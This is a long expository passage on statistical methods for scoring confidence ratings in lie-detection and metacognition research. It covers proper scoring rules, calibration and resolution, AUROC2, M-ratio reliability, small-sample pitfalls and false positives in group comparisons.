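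Weighting makes a high score easier to reach by luck, but it raises A's score enough to more than offset this. A guesser with ten sure answers would have a 0.009 probability of reaching a weighted score of 80%, compared with 0.058 for reaching 14 right answers without weights. Weighting doesn't raise B's score, so the probability for B rises from 0.058 to 0.067.

If a judge gives ten sure answers that count 3 points each and ten unsure ones that count 1, the weighting helps to distinguish the judge from a guesser only if the judge's advantage over chance is at least 1.6 times as large on the sure answers as on the unsure ones. A judge who is right on 60% of the unsure answers would need to be right on more than 66% of the sure ones, and a judge at 70% would need more than 82%. In lie detection, theory predicts almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so weighting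 could easily make a judge harder to distinguish from a guesser.

### Why a judge might misreport confidence

A judge who knows the scoring rule can raise W by giving false ratings. Suppose the scale has three levels with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A judge has a 90% chance of being right on each of five clips, 70% on each of ten and 50% on each of five, and knows these chances. If the judge rates the clips honestly, the expected W is 30/40, or 75%. If the judge gives the ten middle clips the lowest rating instead, it is 23/30, or 77%.

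Putting more weight on an answer raises the expected score only if that answer's chance of being right is higher than the current expected score. To maximize the expected score, the judge should therefore give the highest rating to every answer above that level and the lowest rating to every answer below it. On a scale that starts at zero, the judge should put all the weight on the most certain answer and none on the other 19. The score would then be either 0% or 100%, with an n* of 1.

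Judges can still gain by misstating their confidence when points are added up instead of averaged. Suppose a judge states a probability r of being right and earns r points for a right answer and 1 − r for a wrong one. A judge who is 70% sure expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r points. Reporting 70% therefore earns 0.58 points on average, while claiming to be 100% sure earns 0.70. Any rule that is linear in the stated probability pushes people to one end of the scale.

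In the 1960s and 1970s, test designers looked for scoring rules that would reward honesty. Shuford, Albert and Massengill described such rules in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*. Under these rules, students at any level of knowledge can maximise their expected score only by reporting their real degree of belief. Boldt examined linear and quadratic rules in *A Simple Confidence Testing Format* (1971), for a test in which students choose an answer and state how likely it is to be right.

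### The Brier score

Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a suitable quadratic rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He described more than half a century of controversy over how to grade weather forecasts. In a detection experiment, the judge states a probability r that the answer is right. The penalty is (1 − r)² if it is right and r² if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower scores are better.

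If the judge's real belief is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The choice of r does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (r − q)², is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so the judge minimizes the expected penalty by reporting q honestly. A judge who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast has the best expected score. They trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Such a rule gives judges a reason to be honest only if they know the rule and want the best average score. If a researcher calculates W afterwards without the judges ever knowing about it, they had no reason to misreport their confidence. The psychologist Yates similarly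 notes that researchers can use a score that isn't proper to assess how well stated probabilities match outcomes.

A and B said only "sure" and "unsure", so the researcher has to assign a probability to each word. If "sure" means 0.9 and "unsure" means 0.5, A's penalties are 0.01 for each of the nine correct "sure" answers, 0.81 for the wrong one and 0.25 for each "unsure" answer. They add up to 3.4 over 20 answers, so A's Brier score is 0.17. B's penalties add up to 5.0, for a score of 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time.

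This conclusion about B depends on the chosen probabilities. If "sure" means 0.8 and "unsure" means 0.6, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.22, and B does better than someone who always says 50%. Asking judges for percentages is safer because the researcher doesn't have to guess what the words mean.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.73. B now does worse than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.69. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes the score infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and another, Metaculus, uses the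 logarithmic score.

Researchers often rescale scores against a reference so that 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. If the reference is a constant 50% forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25, A's score becomes 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32 and B's becomes 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these skill scores are generally not proper, even when the original score is. The fixed reference of 0.25 is harmless because the judge's answers cannot change it. A reference based on the judge's own accuracy can give the judge a reason to misreport, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

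### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines several properties of a judge's answers, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the N answers into groups by stated probability. Let n be the number of answers in a group, r the stated probability, p the share that were right, and P the judge's overall accuracy. Then

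Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

calibration = Σ (n/N)(p − r)²

resolution = Σ (n/N)(p − P)²

uncertainty = P(1 − P)

Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability". It measures error, so zero is best, while a larger resolution term is better. With "sure" at 0.9 and "unsure" at 0.5, the terms are:

| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
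| Judge A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Judge B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 14 right, always says 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A's stated probabilities match the results exactly: A was right 90% of the time after saying 90% and 50% of the time after saying 50%. B was right 70% of the time at both levels, so B's stated probabilities were off by 20 points at each.

Siegert shows that the terms are also differences between Brier scores. The calibration term is how much the score falls when each stated probability is replaced with the accuracy of its group. For B, this changes every rating to 70% and lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.21. The resolution term is how much lower the score is with each group's accuracy than with the overall accuracy. For B it is zero, because the groups are equally accurate.

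A researcher can therefore correct poor calibration after the experiment. If a judge says 95% for answers that are right 70% of the time and 80% for answers that are right 55% of the time, the researcher can relabel the ratings as 70% and 55% and still separate better answers from worse ones. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that this kind of correction cannot improve resolution. Relabelling would therefore not help with B. This makes resolution the part of the Brier score that matters most for telling lucky answers from skilled ones.

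Small samples make resolution look better than it is. If a judge gets 14 of 20 right and marks ten answers "sure" at random, the sure and unsure groups will usually differ in accuracy by chance, and the resolution term will average 0.011. B's resolution of zero is a coincidence. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* makes the general point that decomposing a sample's score overstates what recalibration could achieve.

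The uncertainty term here depends partly on skill, because it is calculated from the judge's accuracy. In meteorology it depends on how often it rains, which a forecaster cannot change. Someone who gets 18 of 20 right and says 90% every time has an uncertainty term of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.09. This is much better than A's 0.17, even though the ratings have no resolution. Like confidence-weighted accuracy, the Brier score rewards accuracy and insight together, and only the separate terms show which one produced a good score.

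### Calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the accuracy of each group of answers against its stated probability. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Both of A's points are on the diagonal. B's curve is flat at 70%, so B is underconfident when unsure and overconfident when sure.

A simpler measure subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence. Here it gives zero for both judges, since each has an average confidence and an accuracy of 70%. B's two errors cancel out, so the zero would wrongly suggest that B is well calibrated.

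Confidence ratings can also have good resolution but poor calibration. Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, gives the example of someone who chooses the second-lowest rating for every right answer and the lowest for every wrong one. The ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is badly underconfident.

Many studies, especially those using general-knowledge questions, have found that people overestimate their chance of being right. Guggenmos cautions against inferring overconfidence directly from calibration curves, because random error in the ratings can distort them. Suppose half of a judge's answers have an 80% chance of being right and half have a 60% chance. The judge reports these figures as confidence ratings but mixes up the two a quarter of the time. Answers rated 80% will then be right 75% of the time, and those rated 60% will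 be right 65% of the time. The judge appears overconfident at the higher rating and underconfident at the lower one, although the errors favour neither direction.

Random error in confidence ratings can also explain the "hard-easy effect", the finding that overconfidence is greatest on hard tasks. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a judge who is guessing should always say 50%, so any error raises the rating, while a judge who is always right should say 100%, so any error lowers it. The same kind of random error will therefore make a judge seem overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. When people who barely beat chance at spotting lies say they are 70% sure, some of the gap may come from this error.

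### Testing whether confidence tracks correctness

AUROC2 uses only the order of "sure" and "unsure", not the probabilities attached to them. A has 14 right and six wrong answers, which make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 45 pairs, and the two ratings tie in 34. Ties count half, so A's AUROC2 is (45 + 17) / 84 = 0.74. B's is 0.50. A's score is higher than the 0.67 that theory predicts for an ideal judge with 70% accuracy on clips of uniform difficulty, but with only six wrong answers, a single different rating could change it substantially.

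Fisher's exact test gives the probability that A's ratings would look at least this good by chance. It takes as fixed that the judge got 14 answers right and marked ten "sure". If the ratings were unrelated to correctness, all 38,760 ways of placing the 14 right answers among the 20 clips would be equally likely. In 2,730 of them, nine or more of the right answers fall on sure clips, so the one-sided p-value for A is 0.07. For B, 26,580 of the arrangements have at least seven right answers on sure clips, so the p-value is 0.69.

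A's result narrowly misses the 5% standard. With the same totals, A would have met it only by getting all ten sure answers right, which would give a p-value of 0.005.

Because the total is fixed, the test gives no credit for accuracy. It therefore adds to the binomial test from the beginning, which asked only whether a guesser could have got 14 right. Fisher also devised a way to combine p-values from separate tests. For two of them, the formula is

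combined p = p₁p₂ (1 − ln(p₁p₂))

For A, the product of 0.058 and 0.070 is 0.0041, which gives a combined p of about 0.026. For B, the combined p is 0.17, which is weaker evidence than the binomial result alone. The tests can be combined because, for a judge who guesses throughout and whose ratings are unrelated to correctness, the total does not make a small p-value on the fixed-total test any more likely. The formula gives p-values that are too high for whole-number counts. Listing every possible result for a guesser with ten sure answers shows that the probability of a combined p as low as A's is about 0.012. A researcher should still decide to combine the tests before seeing the data, since choosing the smallest of the three p-values afterwards would overstate the evidence.

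The combined result is evidence that A was not guessing on all 20 clips while assigning ratings at random. It does not show that any particular answer reflected skill, and it does not distinguish accuracy from informative ratings, since either or both can produce a small combined p.

A poor result on the fixed-total test is not evidence of luck either. If a skilled judge has equally good evidence on every clip, their confidence won't help distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. A judge who gets all 20 right will always have a p of 1, because there are no wrong answers to compare. Some people may also be bad at judging how good their evidence is.

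Confident answers can also be lucky. About one in 93 guessers who mark ten answers "sure" will get at least nine right. In a study with several hundred participants, a few would match A's record on sure answers by chance.

Uneven numbers of lies and truths can produce a further false alarm. Suppose 16 of the 20 clips are truthful, and a judge picks each answer by coin toss but feels sure whenever the answer is "truth". A typical result is ten "truth" answers, eight of them right, and ten "lie" answers, two of them right. The fixed-total test gives a p of 0.01, although the judge had no evidence about any clip, because the judge felt sure only when answering "truth", which was usually right. Comparing sure and unsure answers separately for "lie" and "truth" removes the problem. *How to measure metacognition* similarly warns that response bias can distort correlations between confidence and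 accuracy.

Teachers who use confidence ratings to diagnose misunderstandings have the same difficulty interpreting them. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues describe a 1999 scheme in which physics students rated each answer from "totally guessed" to "certain". The scheme treated a wrong answer with high certainty as a sign of a firmly held misconception, and a right answer with low certainty as a sign of guessing. It wrongly counts right answers based on partial knowledge as luck.

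### How to ask for confidence

All these scores depend on ratings that reflect what people actually believe, and the way a researcher asks can change the ratings. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared three methods with 113 students in Paris. Each student saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50 dots, and the difference between the two ranged from zero to 25. The experimenters adjusted the middle level of difficulty to each student's ability. Every student did 100 trials with feedback and used one of these methods throughout:

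- **Direct rating (38 students).** Students chose a number from 0 to 100. They earned 10 cents for each right answer, whatever rating they gave.
- **Quadratic scoring rule (35 students).** Students chose from a list of payment pairs based on the same formula as the Brier score. The pair for 90% confidence paid 9.9 cents for a right answer and 1.9 cents for a wrong one, while the pair for 50% paid 7.5 cents either way. The instructions did not mention probabilities.
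- **Matching probability (40 students).** Students held a ticket that paid 10 cents if their answer was right. They named the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap it for an ordinary lottery ticket with the same prize. The computer then drew a chance between 40% and 100% at random, and made the swap if it was higher than the number they had named.

The matching method rewards honesty because giving a false number can't get students a better ticket and may get them a worse one. A student who is 70% sure but says 50% may have to swap their ticket for one with a 60% chance of winning. If the same student says 90%, they may miss a swap for a ticket with an 80% chance. Every ticket has the same prize, so it does not matter whether the student likes or dislikes risk.

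Under the quadratic rule, a student's attitude to risk can affect the rating. A student who is 70% sure and chooses honestly gets 9.1 cents for a right answer and 5.1 for a wrong one, an average of 7.9 cents. Choosing 50% guarantees 7.5 cents. Someone who dislikes risk may well accept 0.4 cents less on average for a guaranteed payment, and the researcher will then record a confidence of 50%. Even a strictly proper rule can therefore give misleading ratings if people care about more than their average earnings.

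Massoni and colleagues used each student's accuracy to calculate the ratings that an ideal observer would give under signal detection theory, and compared them with the real ones:

| | Direct rating | Quadratic rule | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of exactly 50% | 7.5% | 25.5% | 3.8% |
| Ratings of exactly 100% | 25.0% | 39.8% | 22.6% |
| Distance from the predicted spread of ratings (lower is better) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
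| Correlation between accuracy and AUROC2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| Average shortfall of AUROC2 from the ideal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Under the quadratic rule, almost two thirds of the ratings were at 50% or 100%. Dislike of risk could explain the peak at 50% but not the one at 100%. Massoni and colleagues suggest that students had trouble translating their confidence into payments. Students were overconfident with all three methods. Overall, answers rated 100% were right 87% of the time, while answers rated 50% were right 58% of the time, so some of the answers that students rated at chance were better than guesses.

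Massoni and colleagues recommend the matching method. Its ratings were significantly closer to the predicted spread than those from either alternative, but its advantage over direct rating is less certain than it may appear from the table. The two methods' correlations, 0.41 and 0.25, were not significantly different. The direct scale was also preset to 75%, and many students left it there, which a blank scale would have prevented. Students in that group could use the numbers however they liked, so some may not have meant their ratings as probabilities. Each student used only one method, so differences between the groups could also have affected the results.

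The comparison also assumes that good ratings match the probabilities an ideal observer would give. Xue and colleagues concluded that people normally rate the raw strength of the evidence instead. If so, a method that brings ratings closer to the ideal probabilities may change the judgment as well as measure it.

The last row of the table matters most for finding lucky answers. AUROC2 fell short of the ideal by about the same amount with all three methods, so there is no sign in this experiment that paying for honesty helped people separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A researcher who needs only the order of the ratings can reasonably use a simple scale with no default position. The matching method is more useful for calibration curves and Brier scores, which depend on the stated percentages themselves.

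## How the measures behave with few trials

If Judge A had marked one more of the six wrong answers "sure", A's AUROC2 would have been 0.65 instead of 0.74. In short tests, whether a researcher reports good insight, poor insight or none can depend on luck.

The size of this luck is easy to work out for a judge whose ratings have nothing to do with correctness. If no two ratings are equal, AUROC2 varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of

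√[(R + W + 1) / (12RW)]

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. For 14 right and six wrong it is 0.14. An ideal judge with 70% accuracy would average about 0.67, so after 20 clips perfect insight and no insight differ by little more than one standard deviation. At the same accuracy, the standard deviation falls to 0.06 after 100 clips and 0.03 after 400.

Lie detection needs far more clips. At 54% accuracy, even an ideal judge's AUROC2 is only about 0.53. That judge would need to rate roughly 1,900 clips to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the confidence ratings track correctness at all.

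### What a few changed ratings do

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures by corrupting real ratings from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence. On a small share of trials, Rahnev lowered the rating by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. This should lower the score on any valid measure, and it lowered the scores on all 17.

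Rahnev compared each fall in score with how much the measure ordinarily varies from one block of trials to the next. Altering 2% of the trials lowered the scores by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials, 0.50 in blocks of 100, 0.70 in blocks of 200 and 1.04 in blocks of 400. In a block of 50, 2% is a single trial, so changing one rating by one point lowered the score by about a third of a standard deviation on average.

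Altering the same percentage of trials is easier to detect in long blocks because scores vary less by chance there. In one set of data, meta-d′ averaged 1.14 and fell by about 0.14 for every 2% of trials altered. If meta-d′ is about as precise as the average measure, its scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 in blocks of 50 trials and 0.13 in blocks of 400.

Sixteen of the measures had similar precision. The exception was meta-uncertainty, which comes from a model of how unsure people are about their own uncertainty. Its precision was little more than half the average of the others. Choosing a different measure is therefore unlikely to make up for having too few trials.

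M-ratio has a further problem because it divides one noisy number by another. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, examined the Confidence Database when it held data from 145 studies and 6,912 people. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% of M-ratios were negative and 10% were above 1.5. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, the figures were still 2.4% and 4%. A typical M-ratio was about 0.8, so most of these extreme values probably reflect noise rather than unusual insight.

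Near chance, M-ratio is unstable even in long tests because it divides meta-d′ by a d′ close to zero. Suppose a judge of lies has a true d′ of 0.2, which corresponds to 54% accuracy. After 400 clips, the estimate of d′ will usually fall between −0.05 and 0.45. If the estimate of meta-d′ is 0.2, M-ratio is 4 when the estimate of d′ is 0.05, and 0.5 when it is 0.4. Rahnev advises researchers who use ratio measures to aim for a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy, which lie-detection experiments rarely reach.

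### How many trials a stable score needs

To say that one judge has better insight than another, a researcher needs a reliable score, one that ranks people in much the same order when they are tested twice. Researchers usually express reliability as the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Guggenmos simulated pairs of sessions for 100 people whose insight ranged from ideal to nonexistent. The reliability of M-ratio depended heavily on accuracy. With 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.8 for people who were right 80% of the time, but only about 0.4 for people who were right 60% of the time. At 60% accuracy, reliability was 0.2 with 250 trials and reached 0.6 with about 1,000. Accuracy itself was much more reliable than M-ratio, at close to 1 after about 250 trials.

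Guggenmos found a similar pattern in real data by calculating M-ratio separately from each person's odd and even trials and correlating the two. With fewer than 400 trials in each half, the correlation was 0.6 at best. With that few trials, a person's score in one half was, on average, no closer to their score in the other half than to the group average. The correlation rose to about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and a task that people get right about 80% of the time.

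Reliability may also depend on how researchers collect the ratings. It averaged 0.83 in studies where people gave the answer and the rating in one response, and 0.51 in studies where they gave the rating afterwards. The studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Rahnev found low correlations between days but much higher ones between odd and even trials. The day-to-day figures come from 70 people who judged letter displays on six days, and they measure agreement on a scale where 1 means identical scores.

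| Trials per score | Odd vs even trials, average of 17 measures | Different days, M-ratio | Different days, most stable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Both results can hold because odd and even trials alternate. If a person is tired on Tuesday, or has adopted a new way of using the scale, it will affect both halves of Tuesday's trials. Suppose 40% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, 50% from each person's day-to-day changes and 10% from luck on individual trials. Scores from the two halves of one day will correlate at 0.9, but scores from two different days will correlate at only 0.4.

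Daily changes cannot be the whole explanation, though. They would keep the day-to-day figure at the same fraction of the odd-even figure, but for M-ratio that fraction rises from about 0.27 with 100 trials to about 0.44 with 400. Drifts of attention within a day could account for some of this rise, since neighbouring trials share them and longer blocks average them out. The jump from 0.42 to 0.86 is also suspicious, because the standard formula for lengthening a test predicts that doubling the number of trials would raise a reliability of 0.42 only to 0.59. The odd-even figures may therefore make short tests look more reliable than they are.

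Rahnev attributes Guggenmos's lower figures to studies that mixed several conditions. Rahnev suggests 100 trials as a rough minimum, but recommends 400 for comparing individuals. The day-to-day figures are a better guide for planning a study meant to show that insight is a lasting trait, although they come from a single dataset.

The simplest measure in the table, the difference between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong, was also the most stable. Meta-d′ and AUROC2 were nearly as stable, at 0.71 and 0.73 with 400 trials. All three rise with accuracy, and d′ had a day-to-day agreement of 0.84, so some or all of their stability may come from stable skill at the task.

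These recommendations come from tasks whose trials take seconds. Judging 400 one-minute clips of lies and truths would take nearly seven hours. The analyses also left out weak performers. Rahnev excluded anyone below 60% accuracy, which would remove most judges from a typical lie-detection experiment.

### Insight scores still depend on accuracy

Researchers adopted M-ratio to compare the insight of people with different accuracy. Guggenmos tested whether it allows this by calculating d′ from half of each person's trials and M-ratio from the other half, so that the same lucky answers could not affect both. M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing by it, gave a measure that fell faster, by 0.17. The logarithm of M-ratio showed no clear trend in the main analysis but a weak negative one when Guggenmos pooled people across studies. He concluded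 that no current measure is independent of accuracy.

M-ratio depends far less on task difficulty than the scores it replaced. When Rahnev compared hard and easy versions of the same task, meta-d′ rose by an average of 2.5 standard deviations from hard to easy and AUROC2 by 2.3, while M-ratio fell by 0.2. In a large study, though, even a small bias can produce a statistically significant but false result.

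Lucky guesses are one reason weak performers seem to lack insight. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) describes two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two answers and the other knows six, and both can tell exactly which ones they know. The weaker student guesses two more correctly and the stronger student one more. If each student's ratings for the unknown questions are in random order, AUROC2 averages 0.75 for the weaker student and 0.93 for the stronger one. Their insight is equally good, but the weaker student has more lucky answers with low ratings, which lower the score.

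Vuorre and Metcalfe examined six sets of data from school and university students taking multiple-choice mathematics tests. Students with higher marks had better resolution in every set, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.46. A simulation in which all students had equal insight but could guess produced relationships of about the same size. In a further experiment, the correlation appeared with multiple-choice questions but not when students had to write their own answers.

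The simulation assumed that students either know the answer or guess. The mathematics data fit this assumption best for the weakest third of students, who were right 25% of the time at the lowest confidence level, exactly the rate expected from guessing among four options. The middle third were right 32% of the time at that level and the top third 40%, so stronger students often had some knowledge even when they chose the lowest rating.

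### Undefined scores in very short tests

AUROC2 compares a person's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones, so it is undefined for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong. This is rare in long tests but common in very short ones. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 British adults practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant available, and then solved six problems alone. They rated their confidence after each problem. AUROC2 was undefined for 64 of the 146 people in the control group, which practised without the assistant, and for 303 people (43%) across all five groups.

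In the control group, 44% of people got all six trials right or all six wrong, because people differed so much in skill. If everyone had shared the group's average accuracy of 65%, only about 8% would have done so. Someone with a true accuracy of 95% has a 74% chance of getting all six right, while someone at 50% has only a 3% chance of getting all six right or all six wrong.

Leaving out undefined scores therefore removes mainly the best and worst performers, so the average AUROC2 describes the people in the middle. It also selects for unlucky tests. People with a true accuracy of 90% stay in the analysis only if they make a mistake, and the observed accuracy of those who do averages 79%. Some of the people left out may have had excellent insight, such as those who were certain of every answer and right every time.

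Exclusions can also distort comparisons between groups. Maier and colleagues excluded 35% of the group with the lowest test scores and 44–46% of each of the other four. They found no significant difference in AUROC2 between the groups, but each average came from a differently filtered set of people.

Even when a score can be calculated from a few trials, it is crude. With five right answers and one wrong, there are only five pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare. A person who assigns six different ratings at random has a one in six chance of a perfect AUROC2, because the wrong answer only has to get the lowest rating.

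### Filling empty cells

Meta-d′ needs a count for every combination of item, answer and rating, and in a short test many of these cells are empty. Researchers often add a small number to every cell. *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2023) added one divided by twice the number of confidence levels. This adds two imaginary trials to the whole table, one right and one wrong, with ratings spread evenly over the scale.

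The correction adds two trials, which hardly matter in a 200-clip test but amount to a tenth of a 20-clip test. For the judge with six hits and two false alarms in 20 clips, it lowers d′ from 1.09 to 0.98. With 200 clips and the same proportions, it lowers d′ only from 1.09 to 1.08.

The correction can also create a score when the data contain no information about insight. Suppose two judges each get all 20 clips right, but one says "sure" 15 times and the other says it five times. With the imaginary trials included, the first has an AUROC2 of 0.62 and the second 0.38. These scores differ only because the first judge says "sure" more often. Neither judge could show insight, because neither made a mistake.

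Vuorre and Metcalfe used a similar correction and then repeated the analysis without it. The second analysis excluded many students, but the results were practically the same. Running both analyses is sensible because the correction can create artificial scores, while omitting it can bias the sample by excluding students.

### Combining judges

If each judge gives too few answers for a separate score, a researcher can pool everyone's answers into one table. Pooling is the only option when each judge gives a single answer, because resolution can't be measured from one answer. Levine et al. estimate that about 40% of the studies in one large meta-analysis of lie detection collected only one answer per judge.

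Pooling trials across judges can make it look as if they have insight when none of them does. Suppose one judge gets 18 of 20 right and always says "sure", and another gets 10 of 20 right and always says "unsure". Neither judge's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, but the pooled AUROC2 is 0.74 because the more accurate judge gave the higher ratings.

Pooling answers across judges can also hide insight. Two judges with exactly Judge A's results would each have an AUROC2 of 0.74. If one uses only 4 and 3 on a four-point scale and the other uses only 2 and 1, their pooled AUROC2 is 0.62. Comparing only answers from the same judge avoids both errors, but it excludes judges whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, including anyone who answered only once.

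Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is a compromise between separate scores and pooling. It assumes that the judges' true scores form a bell curve, estimates that curve from everyone's data, and moves each judge's score towards the group average. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the variance of true scores among judges divided by that variance plus the variance due to luck. If luck contributes three times as much as real differences, w is 0.25. A judge with an M-ratio of 1.6 in a group averaging 0.8 would then get an estimate of 1.0.

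Hierarchical fitting limits implausible values, but it makes a judge's estimate depend on who else took part. Guggenmos warns that researchers cannot compare hierarchical M-ratios between studies fitted separately. In his analysis, these estimates also depended more on accuracy than ordinary M-ratios did, falling by 0.19 for each one-unit increase in d′. For individual scores based on fewer than 600 trials, he prefers to set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1.6 to 1.6. Above 600 trials, no such adjustment made a noticeable difference.

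A mixed model keeps every answer in the analysis and uses each answer's confidence rating to predict whether it is right. It can give each judge a separate starting level of accuracy (a random intercept) and a separate strength of the link between confidence and accuracy (a random slope). A model without random slopes is easier to fit, but it assumes that all judges' ratings are equally informative.

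### Which methods find effects that do not exist

Rausch and Zehetleitner tested these methods on 5,000 simulated experiments, which they built by drawing people and trials at random from 46 real datasets. Each experiment had two groups drawn from the same people, so any difference in insight between the groups was due to chance. They also gave everyone a random number, to stand in for something like age or a personality score, and tested whether it was related to insight. A sound method should report a false effect about 5% of the time.

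| Method | False positives, two groups | False positives, random number |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Meta-d′ | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| M-ratio | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Logarithm of M-ratio | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Hierarchical M-ratio, groups modelled separately | 6.7% | – |
| Hierarchical M-ratio, effect modelled directly | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Mixed model without random slopes | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| Mixed model with random slopes | 4.7% | 5.4% |

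The mixed model without random slopes was wrong six times as often as it should have been. If a few people in one group happen to have very informative ratings, this model treats each of their hundreds of trials as separate evidence about the group. More trials per person therefore made the problem worse, but adding random slopes solved it.

The hierarchical method exaggerated the difference between groups when it estimated a separate bell curve for each one, because it pulled each person's estimate towards their own group's average. Modelling the difference directly brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%.

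A false positive rate below 5% is also a problem, because a test that rarely reports false effects misses more real ones. M-ratio's rate was below 5% in the group comparison because its extreme values violate the assumptions of the usual t-test. Taking logarithms of M-ratio helped, as did using a rank-based test, which had a false positive rate of 5.0%.

For every method except the mixed model without slopes, the number of trials had almost no effect on false positives. With a sound method, noisy scores from short tests therefore mostly cause researchers to miss real differences. False positives become more common when researchers try several measures and report only the one that shows a difference. The rate rose to about 8% with two measures and to 17–18% with nine. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend naming the measure publicly before collecting the data.

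### Sampling senders as well as judges

The simulated experiments drew each person's trials separately, so they do not show what happens when all judges see the same few senders. If one honest sender looks nervous, 50 judges may all be confidently wrong about that clip. An analysis that treats these as 50 independent errors will attribute to confidence an effect that comes from one sender. Rausch and Zehetleitner cite an earlier simulation by Murayama and colleagues in which differences between items raised the false positive rate of a commonly used rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, but not that of a mixed model.

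The amount of data in an experiment is the number of judges times the number of judgments each one makes. Fifty judges produce 50 judgments if each rates one sender, and 1,000 if each rates 20 clips. Levine et al. report a median of 41.5 judges from a large meta-analysis, which gives 664 judgments at the usual 16 per judge. Results in that meta-analysis seem to stabilize at about 4,000 judgments, which would take 250 judges rating 16 clips each.

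The total is not enough on its own, because senders differ far more than judges do. Levine et al. cite an estimate that the standard deviation among senders is about seven times as large as among judges. The luck in an experiment's average accuracy has three sources:

variance = (variance among judges / number of judges) + (variance among senders / number of senders) + (remaining variance / total judgments)

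Without the part due to luck, the spreads of 3 points among judges and 8 among senders in their own data shrink to about 1.7 and 7.6. With average accuracy at 55%, the formula gives:

| Judges | Clips per judge | Senders | Total judgments | Standard deviation of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 20 | 2 | 10,000 | 5.4 points |
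| 50 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 10,000 | 1.8 points |

With two senders, recruiting ten times as many judges reduces the uncertainty by only 0.2 points. Going from two senders to 20 reduces it by more than three points without any extra judgments. Researchers tend to recruit more judges instead, because they can test judges in groups, while each sender needs an individual session and often an edited recording.

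Different judges can also see different senders. If 50 judges each watch 20 clips from a pool of 200 senders, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points, slightly lower than with 500 judges who all watch the same 20 senders. A mixed model can then include random intercepts and slopes for both senders and judges, which keeps a few misleading faces from making confidence look uninformative in general.

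## Perception experiments in which people say they are guessing

In perception experiments, people who say they are guessing between two options are often right well over half the time, so some of their guesses must rest on evidence. Researchers can therefore be wrong to attribute a correct answer to luck just because the person called it a guess. Psychologists have applied two tests to such results to argue that people can know something without being aware of knowing it.

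### The guessing criterion

To apply the guessing criterion, researchers look only at the answers that people called guesses. If these answers are more accurate than chance, the people had some knowledge. Since they thought they had none, researchers take that knowledge to be unconscious.

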